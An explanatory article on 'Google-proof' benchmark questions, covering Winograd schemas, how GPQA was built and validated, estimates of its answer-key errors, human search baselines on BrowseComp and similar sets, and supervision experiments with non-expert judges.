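# Google-proof questions: how evaluators write questions that web search cannot answer, and how long they last

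## What does it mean for a question to be Google-proof?

A Google-proof question is a test question that a capable person without the relevant expertise cannot answer by searching the web. Evaluators write such questions for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key that anyone can use to compare AI systems. The term is older than this use and has had several different meanings.

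An evaluator could write two questions about technetium-99m, a radioactive tracer that hospitals use in body scans. The first is "What is its half-life?", and a single search gives the answer, about six hours. The second is about a hospital's generator, a device in which molybdenum-99 slowly decays into technetium-99m. A technician draws off exactly half of the technetium just as its activity peaks. How many hours pass before the activity peaks again?

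Plenty of pages list the two half-lives, 66 hours for molybdenum and 6 for technetium, but probably none has the answer. To find it, a reader has to know that activity peaks when technetium decays exactly as fast as it forms, write down the equation for a two-stage decay with half the technetium missing at the start, and solve for the time of the next peak. The solution is t = ln 6 / (λT − λM), where each λ is ln 2 divided by the isotope's half-life, which comes to about 17 hours. Pages about these generators tend to mention a peak after about 23 hours, which is right when the technician draws off all the technetium (the 6 in the formula becomes 11). A hurried reader will confidently copy that number, which is wrong for this question.

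### Google-proof against whom?

Whether a question is Google-proof depends on who is searching, what tool they use, how much time they have and what is on the web that day. A claim that leaves out any of these is hard to test. The generator question is surely Google-proof for a history graduate with ten minutes, but probably not for an electrical engineer who has never heard of technetium, since she can look up how decay chains work and do the algebra herself. Once somebody posts the worked solution, the question is no longer Google-proof for anyone.

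Benchmarks differ widely in how hard people must search before a question counts as Google-proof. For GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the searchers were highly skilled people from outside the field who spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, has a much lower bar. According to *LakeQA* (2026), its question writers checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and made a question harder if another person could find the answer within ten minutes. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) later used BrowseComp questions to screen its own annotators, who each had to try ten of them using only web search, spend at least two hours before giving up, and solve at least two. So some questions that pass BrowseComp's ten-minute test can be answered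 by people who search for two hours or more.

Whether a question is Google-proof depends as much on the tools used to answer it as on the time allowed. A language model may answer closed-book, without search or any other outside source, using only what it absorbed in training and what it can work out. Or it may run as a search agent, which issues queries, opens pages and reasons over them in many steps. If a person with a browser fails to answer a question, that is only weak evidence of how a model would do in either setup.

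Whether a question is Google-proof depends partly on what is on the web, and that can change. In the early 2000s, players of a game called Googlewhack looked for two-word queries with exactly one result on Google. Publishing a find usually spoiled it, because the page announcing it became the second result.

The guess floor is the accuracy that random guessing gives. If the generator question offers four options (6, 17, 23 and 66 hours), the floor is 25%. GPQA also has four options, and its non-expert baseline, the accuracy of those skilled outsiders with web access, is 34%. If they either found an answer or guessed blindly, they found about 12% of the answers, and the other 22 points came from lucky guesses (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34). This is only a rough estimate, because real people also rule out silly options. Removing the options lowers the floor, but not necessarily to zero. *Probing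 the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of research-level physics problems, points out that physics results often take familiar values such as 0, 1/2 or π, whatever the derivation.

### Three reasons why a search can fail

In its oldest sense, "Google-proof" means that no statistical cue in text gives the answer away. Answering the question doesn't require looking anything up. Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles described below, were a response to the worry that a program could choose the right option just by knowing which words tend to occur together.

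A question can also be Google-proof because no web page contains its answer. CritPt aims for this with newly written problems whose final answers a web search cannot retrieve, although publicly known physics is enough to solve them. *First Proof* (2026) goes further, with ten research questions in mathematics whose answers its team tried to keep private. The team posted the answers in encrypted form, to be opened about a week after the questions came out. They kept a question only if running it through an AI system did not turn up an earlier answer they hadn't known about. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026), a paper on a course in which students write benchmark questions, gives designers a checklist that includes trying combinations of the question's terms in several search engines, to make sure that no page gives the answer by the same route. Neither check can prove that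 the answer is absent from the web, because a better search might still find it.

Other questions have answers that are on some web page, but the searcher doesn't reach that page within the budget. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions of this kind. They are inverted questions, which means the writer starts with a known fact and adds conditions until only that fact satisfies them all. LiveBrowseComp applies a similar idea to recent events. The instructions to question writers in *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), which presents a benchmark of everyday tasks, also fit here because they call for answers "not readily retrievable via standard search engines", and "readily" implies a budget.

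GPQA does not fit neatly into any of these. The non-experts' failure alone doesn't show whether an answer was missing from the web or buried in a specialist paper they never opened. The distinction matters because different kinds of progress could make different questions answerable. Faster and more patient search can find buried answers, but it helps little with a question that needs an unpublished derivation. Answering that question takes a system that can do the derivation itself. Better statistical methods can exploit cues in a question's wording, and this has already happened once.

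### The Winograd schemas and their defeat

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Conversation leaves too much room for bluffing. Levesque wanted short questions with definite answers, and he built them from pairs of sentences. Here is an invented pair:

- Marta lent Ingrid a tent because she was going camping.
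- Marta lent Ingrid a tent because she was staying home.

Changing two words changes whom "she" refers to, from Ingrid in the first sentence to Marta in the second, and an English speaker sees this without effort. Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example. The test presents one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick like "always pick the person named first" scores 50% on average, which is the guess floor.

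The twin sentences defeat tricks based on word order, but tricks based on vocabulary need a separate rule. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), required schemas to be Google-proof, meaning that there should be "no obvious statistical test over text corpora" that reliably picks the right answer. Consider "The gardeners tore out the hedges because they were [allergic/overgrown]." People can be allergic and hedges can be overgrown, so a program that counts how often these words appear near each other will get both versions right without understanding either. The rule excludes this schema, as well as pairs in which both readings are possible but one is much more familiar, such as when "fast" could describe either a cheetah or a donkey.

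In this definition, "Google" means a large body of text, and the imagined cheat is a program that counts words. Levesque and colleagues compared numbers of Google results for a few doubtful schemas, but warned that such counts are unreliable. They also wrote that access to a large body of text would probably not help, provided that nobody had yet posted the answers on the web.

The organisers of a 2016 contest took "Google-proof" rather literally. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz asked for schemas that were Google-proof "to the extent possible", and their rules let the competing programs use Google during the test, under monitoring. The programs gained little from this access. On their contest web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report a best score of 58% on 60 preliminary pronoun problems.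 The round with real schemas never took place.

But had anyone checked that the schemas obeyed the rule? Amsili and Seminck (2017), in *A Google-Proof Collection of French Winograd Schemas*, turned it into a measurement. They adapted 107 English schemas into French and asked whether a simple count could solve them. Their count was mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

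MI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

For the hedge sentence, one would compute this score for "hedge" and "gardener", each paired with "overgrown", and choose the noun with the higher score. Amsili and Seminck took their frequencies from a fixed collection of 1.6 billion words and punctuation marks from French websites, because Google's counts change over time. The method applied to 180 questions and produced scores for 131 of them, of which it answered 55% correctly. Answering only when the two scores were far apart raised accuracy to 70%, but covered just 30 questions. When the unanswered questions were filled in with random guesses, overall accuracy never exceeded 55%.

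That is close to chance, though the result slightly overstates how well the collection resists the test. Amsili and Seminck included 44 schemas, out of 107, whose candidates are proper names, for which word counts are mostly noise. They also acknowledged a bigger limit. The rule excludes "obvious" statistics, but they could not say where obvious statistics end and smart ones begin. They claimed only that their collection resisted tests as simple as their own.

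Statistical methods began solving these puzzles almost at once. One method replaces "she" with each name in turn, giving "because Ingrid was going camping" and "because Marta was going camping", and uses a language model to find which full sentence is more probable. On the standard set of 273 English examples, this scored 64% in 2018 and 71% in 2019 with a newer kind of model, according to *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020). *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a much larger and harder set because models were getting better at the old ones. A model trained further on that new set then scored 90.1% on the 273 examples, a result that *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) dates to November 2019.

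The schemas were only partly Google-proof. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) notes that 37 of the 273 examples contain simple word associations of the kind the rule forbids, and calls Google-proofness "the least achievable constraint". *Back to Square One* (2021) reports a stricter test, which gives credit only when a model gets both twins right. One strong model's score fell from 89.71% to 79.41%. A model that saw the sentences with the two candidates removed still got 40.35% of the pairs right, where guessing gives 25%, so the sentences did contain leftover cues. Those cues don't fully explain the strong model's score, which is still far above chance. The rest of the explanation seems to be that a language model is itself a statistical test over text corpora, though not an obvious one. The rule held only against the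 kinds of statistics that its designers could foresee in 2012.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the challenge, also came to doubt that anyone could apply the rule as written. It was unclear which body of text should be checked for word associations. If the check was a Google search, the result could depend on who searched and when, because Google returns different results to different users and its contents keep changing.

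### What GPQA changed, and why evaluators want the property

The term "Google-proof" acquired its present meaning in 2023 from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. That meaning nearly reverses the older one, which applied to Winograd schemas, questions any adult can resolve, and was meant to stop programs from exploiting text. Most adults can't answer GPQA questions, and they are called Google-proof because educated people with a browser mostly failed to answer them. Evaluators can check this claim by hiring people to search for the answers.

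Evaluators want questions to be Google-proof for two reasons. One is to measure knowledge and reasoning separately from lookup. A model with web access can give the half-life of technetium-99m just by finding a page, but if it gives the 17-hour answer, it has very likely combined several facts correctly, unless it guessed or someone had posted the solution.

The other reason is supervision. AI systems may come to know things that their overseers cannot check, and researchers want to practise for this with questions whose answers a layperson already cannot check. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of what safety benchmarks measure, quotes the hope in the GPQA paper that the difficulty of its questions "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", which are trials of how people can get truthful answers from systems that surpass them.

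A question can serve one of these purposes and be nearly useless for the other. BrowseComp's answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Once a search agent finds one, it can provide the link and a layperson can confirm the answer in a minute, which makes these questions too easy for a supervision experiment. With the generator question, a supervisor given a link to the half-lives would still have to follow the derivation to tell whether the answer is 17 hours or 23.

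## How was GPQA built and checked?

One person wrote each GPQA question and five others tried to answer it. The writer, a specialist in the subject, supplied the answer options and explained the correct one. Another expert in the same field answered the question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it once. A second expert answered the revised version. Three non-experts with web access also tried it. The team then sorted the questions into subsets by who had answered correctly.

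Suppose the writer of the generator question had left out the words "just as its activity peaks". The question would have no single answer, because the time to the next peak depends on how much technetium is left at the start. The first expert would probably notice, and the writer could put the words back. But the revised question would be partly new, so it would have to be tested by someone who, unlike the first expert, hadn't seen the solution.

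In expert validation, a second specialist answers the question without seeing the key, to test whether it has one defensible answer. GPQA needs this step because people can fail a question either because it is hard or because its key is wrong. If the writer mistakenly marked 66 hours as the correct answer, non-experts who copied 23 hours from a web page would be marked wrong, but so would anyone who solved the equation and answered 17. Judged by non-experts' results alone, the flawed question would look more Google-proof than the sound one. Only an expert who answers 17, reads the explanation and objects can show that the key is wrong.

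Mistakes in an answer key can easily make questions seem harder than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine six physics benchmarks, not including GPQA. On one of them, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 61%. The physicists dropped one problem and corrected the wording or answer of 29 others. With the same grading method, the model's average rose to 87%, so most of its apparent errors on this set had come from faults in the problems or their answers.

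### What the experts' 65% means

David Rein, the first author of the GPQA paper, estimates the share of flawed questions from how often expert validators disagreed with the question writers. On the complete set, before any filtering, the validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, so at most 35% of the questions are flawed. The true share should be lower, because the questions are hard and two experts in the same subfield can know quite different things. Rein's team read all the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert admitted a mistake or described how it had happened. Counting these cases as agreement adds about 9 percentage points, which raises agreement to 74% and leaves at most 26% of the questions flawed.

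The 74% could be too high or too low. The experts evidently admitted these mistakes after seeing the writer's answer, and a persuasive explanation might talk someone out of a correct solution, which would inflate the figure. So would lucky guesses, since a random guess has a 25% chance of matching the key. On the other hand, some of the remaining 26% are surely sound questions that an expert got wrong without realising it, which would make the figure too low.

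GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most evaluators report, is meant to keep only the questions with the strongest agreement. Its entry rule uses experts' answers to check that the questions are sound, but descriptions of the rule differ. According to Rein, either both experts answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, say that both experts had to be right. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* adds the condition that most of the non-experts failed, which is meant to make the questions Google-proof.

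Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. The share would be 100% if the expert condition removed every unsound question, but two experts can both reach the writer's answer for the wrong reasons. It would be 74%, the same as in the complete set, if the condition had no effect. Rein suspects that the true share is near 100%, but calls this an intuition because nobody had measured how often experts agree by mistake.

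A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let g be the chance that an expert matches the key on a flawed question, and p the chance on a sound one. If 26% of the complete set is flawed and the two experts' results are independent, the flawed share among questions that both experts pass is:

0.26g² / (0.26g² + 0.74p²)

If experts pick at random when a question is flawed (g = 0.25), p must be about 0.79 for their overall accuracy to be 65%, and the flawed share is about 3%. If experts instead often share the writer's misconception and match the bad key half the time, p is about 0.70 and the flawed share is about 15%. So two expert checks remove most random errors but are much worse at removing errors common in the field.

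### How many Diamond keys are wrong?

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of Rein's estimate, although its purpose was to collect correct and deliberately flawed solutions for experiments on supervising AI. The team had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation of every Diamond question as numbered steps, then asked 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, to check the result. They marked seven of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had already expressed doubt about the answer.

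The specialists were confident in 143 of the other 191 solutions as they stood, and revised or rewrote 45. For the last three, they would only confirm that the rewriting had introduced no new errors. This was a serious check, but it wasn't expert validation in the sense used here, because the specialists could see the answer and a worked solution. It's easier to agree with a solution than to arrive at it alone, so the count of seven may well be too low.

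Another way to look for bad keys needs no experts at all. If a key is right, stronger models should usually match it more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models, with 165 Diamond questions among their material, and looked for questions where the opposite happens. They describe the chance that a model matches the key on a given question as:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

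θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. That leaves c, the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d, the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. For each question they fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits the answers better, models tend to move away from the key as they get stronger, and the question is suspect.

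Six of the 165 Diamond questions (about 4%) were suspect by this test. Across all the benchmarks in the study, a separate check by GPT-5.4 found a wrong or debatable key in 81% of the suspect items. But Land and Bikel didn't trust that check on GPQA, where judging a key takes expertise, so they treated all the Diamond keys as correct. They point out that a good question can produce the same pattern if weak models guess almost at random while stronger ones, with partial knowledge, choose a plausible wrong option. GPQA's wrong options are meant to attract such answers.

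*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three Diamond questions. Independent evidence suggested that the answer key was wrong for one, another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. The paper also warns against using the number of questions where models jointly reject the key as an error rate, because models can share a knowledge gap or misread a question in the same way.

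Both larger counts are close to the 3% that chance agreement would produce and well below 15%, which gives Rein's guess some support. But Recchia's specialists would miss a misconception they shared with the question's writer and original validators, and Land and Bikel's test would also miss it if the models had learned it.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a self-published report by an independent researcher, gives a much higher estimate, claiming that at least 26% of GPQA Diamond, or about 51 questions, is defective. The report first sampled questions that a model had failed, then used two AI models as judges, along with manual review. Sampling this way helps find wrong answer keys but tends to overstate how common they are, because a wrong key is one of the reasons a model fails. Recchia and colleagues had the same problem with a set of 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which they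 had chosen because GPT-4's answer didn't match the key. Two clinicians answered each question without seeing the key, and on 97 questions neither chose the official answer, but that share isn't the error rate of the whole exam. The 26% estimate for Diamond is also hard to reconcile with a review by 20 specialists, who went through every question and disputed seven.

### Do the errors matter?

When people on Twitter found a mistake in one GPQA question, some concluded that they couldn't trust the benchmark. Rein replied that there were surely more mistakes, but that they mattered less than people thought. If 74% of the questions in a set are sound, a model that climbs from 40% to 60% has almost certainly become better at science, since most of the questions it newly answers correctly are sound. The errors only become a problem near the top of the scale. Rein treats the share of sound questions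 as an accuracy ceiling, above which a higher score no longer reliably shows that a model is better at science.

Lucky guesses raise the ceiling slightly. A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the flawed ones would score about 80% on a set where 74% of the questions are sound (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.25 = 0.805). If Diamond's only flawed questions are the seven that Recchia's team found, the same model would score about 97% on it.

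A model that scored 95% on a set in which 26% of the questions are supposedly flawed would have to match the answer key on about four in five of the flawed questions, even if it answered every sound question correctly. That is far more than chance would produce. The simplest explanation is that fewer than 26% of the questions are flawed. Rein suggests a stranger one, that the model has learned to predict question writers' mistakes.

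A good model might answer a flawed question correctly by working out what the writer meant. If the generator question gave technetium's half-life as 6 minutes instead of 6 hours, the literal answer would be about 50 minutes, which isn't among the options. An expert who knows the real half-life would spot the typo and choose 17 hours, and a good model might do the same. Rein describes a real case, one of the physics questions that critics had singled out. The second expert objected to its wording, but the writer had revised the question only once, after the first expert's comments, so the error stayed. One of its formulas was also wrong. A physicist later told Rein that the intended answer was still recognisable from conditions it had to satisfy. A model that gets such a question right shows some understanding of both physics and how people write physics questions.

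Another possible explanation is that the model has seen the answer key. Land and Bikel found a possible case outside GPQA, in reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers. On benchmarks that test which of several responses is best, one reward model agreed with 78% of the keys Land and Bikel had identified as wrong, while comparable reward models agreed with 38%. They suspect that test material leaked into its training data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the answers alone can't show which.

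I think Rein's reply holds for most comparisons. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, removing 140 suspect questions from the test sets moved the average gap between two methods only from 4.1 to 4.4 percentage points. The reply is less convincing when two leading models are a point or two apart on Diamond, because seven flawed questions are worth 3.5 points. Rein argues that it matters more whether a test measures what its makers care about. Questions scraped from the internet or generated by models can easily reach higher expert agreement than GPQA and still fail to measure scientific knowledge and reasoning.

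### What a question costs

GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein roughly estimates that each question took 30 minutes of writing, two expert checks of 15 minutes each and three non-expert attempts of 20 minutes each. That adds up to two hours of skilled work, or about $200.

Dividing the total by the 448 questions in the main set gives a higher cost of about $268 each, and dividing it by only the 198 in Diamond gives about $606. The team also paid for questions that it later filtered out. The non-experts spent over 35 minutes on each question, partly because they were interested and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses.

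At these prices benchmarks stay small, which makes their scores imprecise. For a model that scores 90% on 198 questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about 4 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) ≈ 0.042). Halving that margin would take four times as many questions, nearly 800, and would cost about $480,000 if the cost per Diamond question stayed the same.

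Another 15 minutes of an expert's time costs only about $25, but stricter checking could discard many good questions. If experts miss about a fifth of the sound questions, as in the more favourable version of the rough calculation above, requiring a third expert to agree would discard about a fifth of the good questions that had survived the first two. Giving each expert more time might save some of them, but Rein thinks a more thorough version of GPQA could easily cost high six figures or even seven. Experts would also have to be recruited, and most of the people who know a field best already have good jobs and don't need the extra income, so a project like this depends on their wanting to help test AI.

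## What does a non-expert with a browser and a time limit prove?

Expert validation can show that a GPQA question has one defensible answer, but the claim that people cannot find that answer on the web rests on the non-experts. They scored 34% despite open web access, large bonuses and an average of over 35 minutes on each question. If they guessed at random among the four options whenever they hadn't found the answer, they found about 12% of the answers (k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.34, where k is the share found).

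That estimate depends heavily on how people guess. If they could always rule out one wrong option and guessed among the other three, k falls to 0.01, which means they found almost none of the answers. But wrong options can also be tempting, as the 23-hour figure is in the generator question. If people who hadn't found the answer picked the right option only 15% of the time, k rises to 0.22. Asking each searcher whether they had found the answer or guessed it would narrow this range a lot.

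Even so, the trial is good evidence about the set as a whole. Motivated and capable people could search the whole web and mostly failed. Three people tried each of several hundred questions, and those thousand-plus attempts are enough to estimate the average success rate to within about 3 percentage points if the attempts were independent. The trial is weaker evidence about any single question, because only three people tried each one.

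### Three attempts at one question

GPQA Diamond is supposed to contain only questions that most of the non-experts got wrong. With three non-experts, this means that at most one of them succeeded. If a share p of all such searchers would choose the right answer, the chance that a question passes is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

The table gives this chance for three kinds of question, along with the chance of passing a stricter rule under which all three searchers must fail.

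| Searchers who would choose the right answer | Passes if at most one of three succeeds | Passes if none of three succeeds | Searchers' average score on questions that pass the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing) | 84% | 42% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 25.0% |
| 70% | 22% | 3% | 29.2% |

A question that 70% of searchers can answer isn't Google-proof, but it would have more than a one-in-five chance of passing the first rule. Suppose a batch of 100 questions contains 70 on which searchers can only guess and 30 that half of searchers can answer. About 59 of the 70 and 15 of the 30 would pass, so the rule would reduce the share of answerable questions only from 30% to 20%.

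The stricter rule removes far more of the answerable questions, but it also discards 58% of the questions on which people can only guess, and each of those cost about $200 to write and check. The rule works much better for questions without answer options, because blind guesses are almost never right. *LiveBrowseComp* applies it to questions of this kind. Three people try each question, and the team drops it if any of them solves it within 30 minutes.

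The last column of the table shows why the non-experts' scores are easy to misread. The first rule removes every question that two or three searchers got right, so the same searchers cannot average more than one in three on the remaining questions. If each searcher has a chance p of answering correctly, their expected score on those questions is p/(1 + 2p). That is 16.7% on questions where they purely guessed, well below the 25% guess floor, and 25% on questions that half of all searchers could answer. A score below 25% from these searchers is therefore not extra evidence that the questions resist search. Only new searchers, whose results were not used to choose the questions, could provide that evidence.

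If three new searchers all fail a question without answer options, up to 63% of searchers could still be able to solve it, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 failures in a row. At about $33 an attempt, roughly what GPQA's budget implies, this would cost nearly $1,000 per question.

### BrowseComp's two hours

BrowseComp asks for short free-form answers, so guesses are almost never right and the human score needs no correction for them. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, experienced human trainers attempted 1,255 of the questions and gave answers to 29.2% of them within two hours. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the key, so the trainers correctly answered about 25% of the questions they attempted.

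The trainers gave roughly 366 answers, and about 50 differed from the key. Most of the 50 may be mistakes, but a searcher can also find a second answer that fits every condition, or be right where the key is wrong. Weights & Biases reports that about 21 questions were dropped from the original collection because their reference answers were ambiguous or incorrect.

People's raw scores were higher on GPQA (34%) than on BrowseComp (25%). After the correction for guessing, they found about 12% of the answers on GPQA and 25% on BrowseComp. BrowseComp's searchers could spend far longer on a question, so the gap doesn't mean GPQA is twice as Google-proof.

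The two groups were also non-experts in different senses. GPQA's searchers lacked the question writers' years of training. Most BrowseComp questions don't belong to a field anyone trains in, and its searchers, if anything, had more practice than most people at this kind of search. So the GPQA trial tests whether a clever outsider can make up for missing expertise with a browser, while the BrowseComp trial tests how far a practised searcher can get by persisting.

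People tend to overstate results like these when they repeat them. The trainers correctly solved about a quarter of the BrowseComp questions within two hours, but *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as questions that even humans with a browser "can't solve within 2 hours", which treats an average over the whole set as a property of every question.

### What the rules of the trial decide

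K-BrowseComp is a set of browsing questions about Korean culture, institutions and media. Its human trial shows how much the rules matter. Lee and colleagues gave each of 60 questions to one of four native Korean speakers, who had 30 minutes and could use search engines but no language models. The searchers answered nine questions correctly and seven incorrectly, and ran out of time on the other 44.

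If the same questions had come with four options and the searchers had guessed on those 44, they would have got about 11 more right, for a total of 20 out of 60, or 33%. That is almost the same as GPQA's 34%, although these searchers found only 15% of the answers. Options also help searchers beyond guessing, because they can look up each option and see which one fits. The correction formula counts that as finding the answer, although the same person might not have found it without the list.

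Letting people give up also affects how they compare with models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the 60 questions correctly, nearly three times as many as the people did, but it also gave 24 wrong answers. When they did answer, the people were right 56% of the time and the model 52%. That difference is too small to mean anything with so few questions, and the similar rates suggest that much of the model's lead came from answering more often. The conditions also differed, because the people had a time limit and the model had a limit of ten searches.

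The time limit may matter most. Someone who fails to answer a question in 30 minutes might still answer it in 60. *LiveBrowseComp* comes close to testing this directly. For each of its questions, three people had tried for up to 30 minutes and failed. A separate group, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, then solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried. They also solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions, close to the result of BrowseComp's own trial. The second group may have been better searchers than the first, so the extra time may not fully explain their success.

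Badly paid non-experts may quit early, and a failure after three minutes counts the same as a failure by someone who has tried everything. Poor pay can therefore make almost any question look Google-proof. GPQA's bonuses were meant to guard against this, and the average time of over 35 minutes suggests that people did try.

It is harder to settle who counts as a non-expert. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits its purpose of finding out how close a system is to human performance. It would be a poor choice for testing whether questions are Google-proof, because weaker searchers make questions look harder to search for. We learn very little if a random adult fails the generator question, but it would be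 much stronger evidence if an electrical engineer with an hour to spare failed it. GPQA therefore sets a more demanding test by using highly skilled outsiders. However, the organisers still have to decide where a field ends, and a chemist who tries a nuclear physics question is much less of an outsider than a botanist.

"Unrestricted web access" had a fairly clear meaning when search engines returned only a list of links. They now also show AI-written summaries above those links, so a searcher who obeys a ban on language models may still read the output of one. Evaluators who ban language models therefore need to report how they enforced the ban. If they allow them, the trial partly tests the model.

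### What a human baseline should report

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 146 papers included one and 305 did not, so about a third compared models with people.

When there is a human baseline, readers need to know how the evaluators obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, and its rules are easy to apply to Google-proof questions. A report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. It should also describe the conditions of the human test, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the AI system's test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

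K-BrowseComp does rather well by this standard. It reports the number of searchers, their native language, the time limit, the permitted tools and the number of unanswered questions, and it compares people and model on the same 60 items. Unlike a bare "humans score 15%", these details also show that the baseline rests on only four people. One unusually good or bad searcher, assigned about a quarter of the questions, could shift the result noticeably.

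Developers' reports have been less consistent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from the spring of that year with the STREAM criteria. All three included several of the recommended details, but they included many others inconsistently and all omitted a few. The comparison covers evaluation details in general, so it doesn't show that human baselines were the worst-reported part.

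Neither this standard nor the proposal for representative samples addresses the filtering problem from the table above. A report on Google-proof questions would also have to state whether the people whose score it quotes are the same people whose failures were used to select the questions.

### Judges who cannot look up the answer

The trials also serve the second purpose of Google-proof questions, which is to practice supervising AI systems that are more knowledgeable than their overseers. Such an experiment needs a judge who doesn't know the answer, a model that may be able to give it, and an expert answer key to check the judge's decision. Ideally, the experts also outperform the model. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues found that experts did so on only some combinations of tasks and question sets, which the researchers consider more useful for studying supervision.

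If the judge can look up the answer, the experiment mostly measures the judge's ability to look things up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes this problem in research on debate, a method in which two models argue and a judge decides which is right. In earlier experiments, the question was about a passage of text. Debate could help judges who couldn't see the passage, but it helped less when they could read it. Some of the benefit had apparently come from debaters quoting useful evidence, rather than from judges getting better at checking arguments.

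Google-proof questions let experimenters keep a judge ignorant of the answer while allowing web searches. Hiding the evidence also keeps the judge ignorant, but it is artificial, since real overseers will have a browser.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Confirmation bias*, using 48 two-option questions broadly similar to GPQA's. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that hardly anyone speaks. The team wrote the Lojban questions from scratch and altered the others so that searching for the exact wording wouldn't turn up the answer. Experts verified the answers.

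The judges were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. For each question, they first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer written by GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and adjusted their probabilities. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to research. Everyone then searched the web for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and using no generative AI, before giving a final probability.

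GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The judges were right 73% of the time with the research list and 74% without it, so a judge who skipped the research and accepted every answer would have done slightly better than either group. At about 20 minutes a question, the experiment took roughly 1,700 hours of searching.

More worryingly, the judges were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. On average this moved their probabilities towards the correct option, but only because the model was right most of the time. They seem to have found pages that agreed with what they had just read. They could sometimes have found the evidence they needed, since experts judged that, for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, at least one point on the research list was likely to steer a non-expert in a helpful direction.

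This experiment also gives a little evidence about the effect of pay. The first 67 judges earned a flat $17.50 per question. For the other 39, the team added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and let them stop searching early once they reached a conclusion. Among judges without the research list, accuracy was 74% under both schemes. This is only a hint that bonuses may do more to keep people searching than to help them find the answer, because the team didn't assign people to the schemes at random and changed the instructions at the same time.

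Judges' prior knowledge can also spoil a supervision experiment. In a separate study, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people similar two-option questions before letting them talk to a weaker model. Unaided, they scored 55%. If they knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.55, so k = 0.10, or about one answer in ten. Earlier research had found that people working with a language model could beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia's team reanalysed those data and concluded that the judges had probably benefited from knowledge the model lacked. A judge can do well by answering the questions she knows and trusting the model on the rest, but this works less and less as models learn more. A low non-expert baseline helps rule out this strategy.

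Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured prior beliefs directly. They collected 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one assigned answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

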